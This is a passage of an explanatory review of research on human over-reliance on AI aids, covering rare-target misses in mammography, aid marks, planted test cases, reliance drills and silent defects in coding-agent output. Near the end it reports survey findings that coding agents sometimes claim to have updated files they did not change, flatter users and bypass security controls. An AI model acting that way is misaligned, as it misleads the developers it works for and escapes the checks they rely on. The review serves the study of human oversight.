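The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think the patients are real. But a false alarm in the clinic would send a healthy woman for more tests, while one in the laboratory harmed nobody, so the radiologists had a reason to report cancer more readily in the laboratory. A cleaner comparison would be hard to arrange, because radiologists would notice if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory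 test at 1% prevalence would need thousands of healthy mammograms.

Reluctance to report a rare disease is not necessarily a mistake either. At the clinic's error rates, people reading 10,000 mammograms with 30 cancers would miss nine cancers and raise about 1,990 false alarms. At the laboratory's rates, they would miss about four cancers and raise 2,690 false alarms, or roughly 130 more false alarms for each extra cancer found. The real number of false alarms is probably lower, since *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about skin lesions, reports that 5–10% of screening mammograms need more testing.

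### Why people miss rare targets

Researchers usually say that people miss rare targets because they want more evidence before they say one is present, and because they stop searching sooner. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people made fewer eye movements when targets were rare, and more often failed to look at the target.

The radiologists' results fit a mixture of the two. If they had only become stricter, their d′, which measures how well someone tells two categories apart, would have stayed the same, but the published error rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory.

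People who search for longer find more rare targets. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested 141 students on a task in which 10% of the images contained a target, and found a correlation of 0.79 between their accuracy and the time they took to answer "absent". But Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that making people take longer does not help. Presumably the extra time helps only if they spend it searching.

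Feedback can make the effect stronger. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes recent experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which rare targets made people less willing to report them only if they learned whether their answers were right. Each time people learn that "absent" was correct, they have more reason to expect no target in the next image. A clerk who opens every file gets similar feedback when the model is good, so even careful checking could make the clerk quicker to assume that the next claim is fine.

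### When to show the aid's marks

A computer aid has an error rate that is separate from the prevalence of the disease, so there are two rates to keep track of. In Kunar's experiments, 10% of the mammograms contained a cancer, and the aid was wrong on 26.5% of all the mammograms.

The aid marked suspicious areas with a red box. In images with cancer, it put the box on the cancer 60% of the time, put it somewhere else 20% of the time, and showed no box 20% of the time. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images. The participants, 20 in each of two experiments, had no training in reading mammograms beyond a short lesson on what the cancers looked like.

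Kunar compared showing the aid's boxes from the start with making them available only after people had given a first answer. In one experiment, people could then ask to see the boxes. In the other, they always saw them before giving a final answer.

| | On request, compared with at once | Always after a first answer, compared with at once |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed overall | 32% vs 26% | 21% vs 29% |
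| Box on the cancer | More missed | More missed (11% vs 6%) |
| Box in the wrong place | No significant difference | Fewer missed |
| Cancer with no box | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| False alarms | 17% vs 30% | No significant difference |

When people could choose whether to see the aid's output, they asked for it on only 34% of images. This helps explain why they missed more of the cancers the aid had correctly marked and raised fewer false alarms.

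Kunar recommends always showing the marks after a first search, which US regulators already require. The advantage of this method came from images on which the box was in the wrong place, which makes it hard to interpret. Participants only had to answer "present" or "absent", so someone who mistook the boxed area for a cancer would get credit for finding the real one. They spent about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.3 seconds on the first, so they probably didn't search the image again. Kunar suggests they trusted the aid to have found something they had missed. If so, some of the improvement came from over-reliance that happened to produce the right answer.

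Neither method significantly reduced misses when the aid left a cancer unmarked. Searching before seeing the aid's marks may even make people's first search less thorough. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who knew that marks would follow looked at less of the image on their first search than people who had no aid.

### The wording of the aid's messages

Some newer aids give a message about the whole image instead of marking part of it. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested these messages on 152 people in four experiments. Again, 10% of the images contained a cancer, but this aid was right on only 67% of images. It correctly reported 20 of the 30 cancers each person saw, and wrongly reported a cancer on 90 of the 270 healthy images.

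In two experiments, a message appeared only when the aid detected a cancer. In the other two, the aid also labelled the remaining images "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". People missed more cancers when every image had a message. Labelling every approved claim "no problems found" might likewise do more harm than using no label, though these experiments did not involve checking claims.

Patterson and Kunar also compared "Cancer Present" with "Cancer Likely". People missed more cancers when the aid had not reported them than when it had, and the definite wording widened this gap. Yet people missed the fewest cancers overall when the aid said "Cancer Present" and gave no message on other images. The aid reported twice as many cancers as it missed, so a more persuasive message could help more often than it hurt. False alarms rose when the aid wrongly reported a cancer, whatever the wording.

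One strange result makes the comparison of wordings shaky. People who saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images missed more of the cancers that the aid had correctly reported than of those it had not correctly reported. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this, and it did not happen when every image had a message.

Warning people about an aid's drawbacks can help if the warning is strong enough. In Kunar and Watson (2023), *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, an initial warning made no difference, but a stronger one reduced over-reliance, including when cancers were rarer.

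### An AI that over-diagnoses a rare disease

An aid can also get the prevalence of a disease wrong. When a model's training data contains far more examples of one category than of another (class imbalance), the model may predict the larger category too often. People make a related error, called base-rate neglect, when they give too little weight to how common something is.

In a 2025 experiment, von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide from ten symptoms whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, after telling them that dengue was very rare in Europe. Participants answered before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. One AI was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue, so it diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers selected 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each AI, so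 half of the diagnoses shown from each were wrong.

People mostly under-relied on the unbalanced AI. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced AI. They also resisted its mistakes more often, keeping a correct first answer 75% of the time, compared with 58%. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the lopsided pattern of errors and stopped following the AI's advice, a form of algorithm aversion.

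But participants also had good reason to reject a dengue diagnosis, because they had read that dengue was very rare. The researchers, however, had generated as many imaginary patients with dengue as with colds. Some of the apparent under-reliance may therefore have come from people sensibly using what they had read.

The unbalanced AI's advice still pushed their final answers towards dengue. Over the 60 cases, their first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's diagnosis for each case, also drifted towards dengue. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the AI's bias strengthening the participants' own, although they added the analysis of change over time after registering their plan.

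### Are an aid's errors rare targets?

Whether the low-prevalence effect makes people overlook an AI aid's rare mistakes depends on the kind of mistake.

Suppose an aid marks 27 of the 30 cancers in 10,000 mammograms and wrongly marks 500 healthy images. Cancer is present in 0.3% of the images, and the aid is wrong on about 5%. Nearly all of its errors are false marks, which a radiologist would see often. The other three errors are missed cancers, hidden among 9,473 unmarked images.

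| | Images | Cancers | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 527 | 27 | 5.1% |
| Unmarked | 9,473 | 3 | 0.03% |
| All | 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% |

The comparison is close to exact for cancers the aid fails to mark, because a radiologist reading the unmarked images is searching for a target about ten times rarer than cancer is overall. The low-prevalence effect could lead the radiologist to miss those cancers even without any particular trust in the aid. False marks are different because they draw the radiologist's attention to where the error is.

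This is still an inference, and the experiments with computer aids do not test it. The aids erred on a quarter to a third of images in the studies by Kunar and by Patterson and Kunar, and on half of the cases in the dengue experiment. Kunar cites work by Drew and colleagues in which an incorrect mark did more harm when targets were rare than when they were common, but that work varied how often targets appeared, not how often the aid erred. The flight-simulator studies of highly reliable systems come closer to testing the inference, although their participants were watching for equipment failures.

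A direct test would vary the two rates separately, which would take many images. Kunar's participants needed about two hours to view 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which showed cancer. If the aid had failed to mark only 2% of those cancers, each session would have included only two of the errors that matter for this test.

### Planting extra targets

If people miss targets because they expect few of them, adding more might help. Chen and Howe describe a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage without feedback. Only 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images in which half contained a target and people learned whether they had been right.

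With the bursts, people missed rare targets at no higher a rate than frequent ones. They also raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to say "present" but no better at telling which bags contained targets. Peltier and Becker note that, of the seven remedies Wolfe's team tried, only the bursts increased detection. Two later studies, one with airport screeners and one with specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer, found that bursts also made people better at distinguishing targets from other images.

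The bursts added 400 images to a workload of 1,000, and Chen and Howe report that the effect of the bursts wears off within a few dozen images. The planted targets also have to resemble the real ones. When people searched for tools, frequently showing one tool helped them find a rarer one, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a rare gun.

Chen and Howe planted targets throughout the task instead of in bursts. In breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, two readers check each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. The researchers asked whether one reader could do as well if the time saved went into "catch trials", planted images that always contain a target. They told participants about these images and gave feedback only on them. Real targets appeared in 4% of the test images. Adding about seven catch trials for every ten test images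 raised the overall figure to 44%.

In two experiments with artificial images, catch trials probably led people to find more targets than double reading did, but also to raise more false alarms. In the experiment whose targets looked more like tumours, false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and people showed no sign of having become better at distinguishing targets. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. Because they compared catch trials with double reading, which is already a safeguard, their results don't show whether catch trials would help someone who works alone.

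Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a similar idea on a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants looked for cancerous blood cells. A third of the images were test cases with known answers, and participants received feedback on them. The researchers put cancerous cells in either 20% or 50% of the test cases, while the rate in the ordinary images was 20% for everyone.

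In the groups where 20% of the test cases were cancerous, people missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the ordinary images and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the non-cancerous ones. In the groups where 50% were cancerous, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms. Incentives may explain part of this difference. Only the test cases counted towards the prizes, and people could not tell in advance which images those were, so the best way to win in the 50% groups was to answer as if half of all the images were cancerous.

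Epping and colleagues also tried correcting people's answers afterwards. They asked some participants for the probability that a cell was cancerous, then adjusted it with a formula:

ln(adjusted odds) = α × ln(original odds) + β

α makes the answers more or less extreme, and β moves them all up or down. The researchers chose both values using the test cases, whose true answers they knew. They adjusted each person's answers, averaged nine people's answers for each image and then adjusted the averages. When 20% of the test cases were cancerous, this procedure missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, with about 3% false alarms. Combining nine people's yes-or-no answers missed 28%. An office could use the method only if it had several people to judge each case.

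### Planting mistakes in an AI's output

Adding extra cancers changes how often people see the disease, but changing how often they see the AI's mistakes would require planting mistakes. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose doing this as a routine workplace test. In a "reliance drill", an organization secretly makes an AI's output worse and checks whether the user follows its advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. Companies already test their staff in a similar way with fake scam emails.

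In one example, doctors use an AI to draft replies to patients, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a planted medical error. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the system stops the email and the doctor learns of the mistake. The hospital can offer training to doctors who keep missing planted errors.

Evans and colleagues showed that cases can be planted in a working hospital, and suggest that this could become a routine way to audit radiologists. Their planted mammograms carried invented patient names, so a wrong answer could not harm anyone, but the drills Hunter and colleagues propose would sometimes alter advice about real people. Hunter and colleagues suggest letting doctors suspend drills in an emergency, and say that drills for work such as nuclear command should take place only in a separate training environment. They also warn that drills could make staff anxious, lead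 them to use unmonitored AI tools or teach them to reject good advice.

Hunter and colleagues did not test whether drills work. One planted error per 1,000 drafts would hardly change how often people see mistakes. If 1% of the AI's drafts already contained an error, the drills would raise the rate to about 1.1%, a far smaller change than Chen and Howe's catch trials made. Any benefit would have to come mainly from the feedback, or from knowing that a draft might be a test.

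Drills may be more useful for measuring over-reliance. A doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted emails a day would get a planted error about once every 20 working days. Catching ten in a row would take about 200 working days, and the doctor could still be missing as many as 26% of such errors, by the same calculation as for the clerk's clean record. A hospital with 100 such doctors would get about 100 results in 20 working days, enough to estimate roughly what share of planted errors its staff catch, but not to identify which doctors miss them.

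For a first trial, Hunter and colleagues suggest giving at least 150 medical students a set of difficult questions. Some students would work alone, some would have an AI's help, and some would have the same help plus one or two planted mistakes, with feedback on how they handled them. The researchers would compare total scores as well as over-reliance, in case the drills made students reject good advice. An optional fourth group would get the planted mistakes without feedback, to test whether people learn from seeing more errors or only from finding out that they missed one.

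## Coding agents whose defects go unnoticed

A coding agent is an AI model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Developers who use one may never learn that it made a mistake, whereas a doctor who missed a planted error in a reliance drill would find out at once. The code can work in every case anyone tries, then fail months later when a customer asks for a refund.

A coding agent whose mistakes go unnoticed can look as reliable as one that rarely makes them. Suppose one agent gets one task in 50 wrong, and automatic tests catch the mistake. Another gets ten in 50 wrong, but nine of its ten mistakes are in situations the tests don't cover. A developer who looks only at the test results will see one failure in 50 from either agent. Test results from another 500 tasks would not reveal the difference, even though light checking may be reasonable for the first agent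 and risky for the second.

### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice defects of this kind. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, used a coding agent to write six short functions. Each function had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

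For each participant, the agent wrote correct code on two tasks. On two others, its code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. On the last two, its code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but was wrong. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

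Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The rate ranged from 9 in 12 for the billing task to 1 in 12 for a task in which the agent treated back-to-back classes as overlapping. After 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident after missing a defect as after fixing one.

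This breakdown of the silent-defect tasks shows that they had usually done some checking. The last row includes two defects that people resolved without going through all the earlier steps.

| What people did | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Tested something specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
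| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved it | 10 | 18 |

Many people reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five cases, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it, much like the Berlin students who opened the right readings but misread them.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code, so the difference doesn't show that people would have caught more defects by looking longer.

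Skill mattered too. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects, and the six beginners resolved 17%. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference. Some of the beginners may have been unable to find the defects, in which case their misses were not over-reliance in the strict sense.

### What people learned from failures

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, compared with 10 of 36 before, and the improvement remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty. They did extra checks about as often as before, but chose better checks and understood the results better. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect "a trap" and check more thoroughly.

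This fits the idea that people check better after learning that they missed errors. But everyone saw the results, so practice could also explain the improvement. Suspecting a trap is also more reasonable in an experiment than at work.

People seem to have learned less from visible failures. They resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it, although by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure. They possibly learned less because a visible failure also shows the automatic checks working. People see that the agent makes mistakes, but may be reassured that the checks will catch the next one. In the results after the first round, however, they could see that code had passed the checks and was still wrong.

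The order of the tasks may have mattered. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people more alert and that a single success can undo the effect. They call the evidence suggestive because the second figure comes from only six people.

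This evidence is weaker than the contrast makes it look. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, those six people should have resolved roughly 39% of the defects, the rate for silent defects that came before the visible failure in their round. They resolved one of 11, or 9%. The 50% rate immediately after a failure is not clearly higher than 39%, so the contrast comes mostly from six people doing unusually badly. With a 39% chance of success on each task, they would resolve one or none of 11 about 4% of the time. In the Berlin simulator, an early failure was still affecting people's checking two hours later.

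The experiment also provides little evidence about rare errors, because four of the six tasks contained a defect. Someone who noticed only the visible failures would have thought the agent was wrong on a third of the tasks, when it was wrong on two-thirds. The closest thing to evidence about agents with a long record of good work comes from the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 other people, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

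### Learning only from checked cases

People who miss a defect also miss a chance to correct their opinion of the agent. This affects people who overrate the agent more than it affects those who underrate it.

Suppose 100 developers each carefully check the first 20 changes made by an agent that gets 5% of them wrong. About 36 developers will find no mistakes. If they then stop checking, any overconfidence in the agent will last unless a defect causes visible trouble. The other 64 will have found at least one mistake, which gives them a reason to keep checking. Some of them will at first think the agent is worse than it is, but further checks will bring their estimates closer to 5%.

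The reverse happens when someone abandons a good model after an unlucky start. They no longer see its successes, so their low opinion lasts. Among people who keep using the model, lasting misjudgments of it are more likely to be too favorable.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, builds this kind of learning into a computer simulation. Each of 400 simulated users repeatedly chooses whether to do a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. The users keep running counts of right, partly right and wrong answers, and these determine their trust:

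trust = (right + ½ × partly right) ÷ total

When a person checks an answer, it adds to the count for its true category. An answer accepted unchecked adds a smaller amount, possibly to a better category than it deserves.

For example, suppose all three counts start at 1, so trust is 1.5/3, or 0.5. If a user checks a wrong answer and adds 1 to the wrong count, trust falls to 1.5/4, or 0.375. If the user accepts the same answer unchecked and adds 0.3 to the partly right count, trust is 1.65/3.3, which is still 0.5.

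In the simulation, trust in a poor AI ended at 0.497 when users learned about it by checking and at 0.534 when they did not. The gap is small, and its direction follows from assuming that unchecked answers look better than they are. The simulation shows what would happen if people judged answers this way, but it is not evidence that they do.

The effect was much larger when simulated users could see others accepting answers unchecked and found it more attractive to do the same. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the share of decisions in which users checked fell from 29% to 0.2% as this influence grew. Making checks easier helped only a little, but letting users see others' checks could restore checking almost completely if the influence was strong enough. An office could test this by letting clerks see how often their colleagues open the files.

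### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Lu and Yin (2021) found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that people who never learn whether a model was right judge it partly by how often it agrees with them.

In the first experiment, 301 people predicted speed-dating outcomes with a model's help and got no feedback. The first 20 cases were ones where most people felt sure, although most were wrong on six of them. The model gave the popular answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but it was right on 14 of the 20 in every group.

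The model that always gave the popular answer made the same six mistakes as most people. The model that gave that answer least often was right on those six cases but wrong on six others that most people got right. Both models were equally accurate, but only the second could have corrected people's confident mistakes.

All the groups then saw identical predictions on ten new cases. People who had used the most agreeable model switched to its answers significantly more often than those who had used the least agreeable one. Greater agreement earlier on also made people more likely to end up with the model's answer when it was wrong. A model that shares a person's blind spots can thus seem reliable to them as long as nobody else checks its answers.

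Something similar could happen when developers ask a coding agent to test its own work, as some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did. If the agent based its code on a wrong assumption about how refunds work, it may base the tests on the same assumption. The code would then pass the tests despite handling refunds incorrectly.

In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Those told 80% relied on it more, and how often the model had agreed with them earlier no longer made a significant difference overall. Among people told 80%, those whose model had often disagreed with them relied on it slightly more, though this could be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that these people began to doubt themselves when they learned the model had been mostly right despite the disagreements.

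One overall figure was therefore enough to replace agreement as a guide. To produce that figure, someone has to find out the right answers, which for silent defects means testing more than the automatic checks do.

In a third experiment, again without feedback, people relied less on the model after disagreeing with it on cases they felt sure about, but only if they had also felt sure about the cases where they agreed. People seem to weigh the agreements and disagreements together instead of just counting them.

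### Users who have met failures before

A survey found that experienced users of AI agents were not wary of the failures they had met, which suggests that seeing failures does not make people permanently more cautious. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) first used Reddit posts to identify 23 ways agents fail their users, such as claiming to have updated a file they had not changed. They then surveyed 73 people, who each read about five kinds of failure, said whether they had experienced them and rated them on five-point scales.

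People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate to an agent again. Mittal and colleagues compare this to the description-experience gap.

But the survey recruited only frequent users of agents, so it missed anyone who had given up on them after a bad failure. Suppose 100 users meet the same kind of failure. Half rate its seriousness 5 and half rate it 2, for an average of 3.5. If half of those who rated it 5 then stop using agents, the average among the remaining 75 users falls to 3.0. This half-point drop is nearly as large as the one in the survey, even though no one changed their rating.

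People who have experienced a failure may also have good reasons to rate it as less serious. They more often described practical responses, such as changing their instructions or reviewing the agent's work, and a problem is less serious to someone who knows how to handle it. Others may have experienced only a mild version of the failure.

People can also report only the failures they noticed. Of the 16 who rated excessive flattery, 13 said they had experienced it, but only five of 17 said an agent had bypassed a security control. Flattery is easy to notice, but agents may have bypassed controls without some of the other 12 knowing. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the ones people rated most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice.

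People may not recall even the failures they notice. When Mittal and colleagues first asked for an example, only 36 of the 73 people described a specific failure of the kind the survey covered. After reading descriptions of such failures, people said they had experienced the one described in 187 of 365 cases. Some may have been too quick to match a description to their own experience, but the gap suggests that a developer's general impression of an agent could leave out many of the failures they have seen.

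### Approving actions without reading them

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show that users approve without reading. The same users do reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission requests turned off.

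To see whether people read the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Errors were rarer for these testers than for the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, since the dangerous command could come after dozens of ordinary ones. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with people learning to stop reading after a run of harmless requests. But tiredness could have the same effect, and the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. All the testers worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could not harm anything of their own. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic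 check.

Independent evidence also suggests that approving agents' actions without close review is common, but it does not confirm the cause. In an interview for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described clicking through repeated requests without looking at them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reading the code would not necessarily protect them, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

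Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy users of agents probably both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests, so knowing about failures may not have made these developers careless.

New users let an agent do everything without asking in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an earlier Anthropic study. Wu and colleagues cite session records in which experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. These users may therefore have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which can be a sensible use of their time. But people interrupt when something looks wrong, so they have no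 reason to interrupt when a defect shows no signs.
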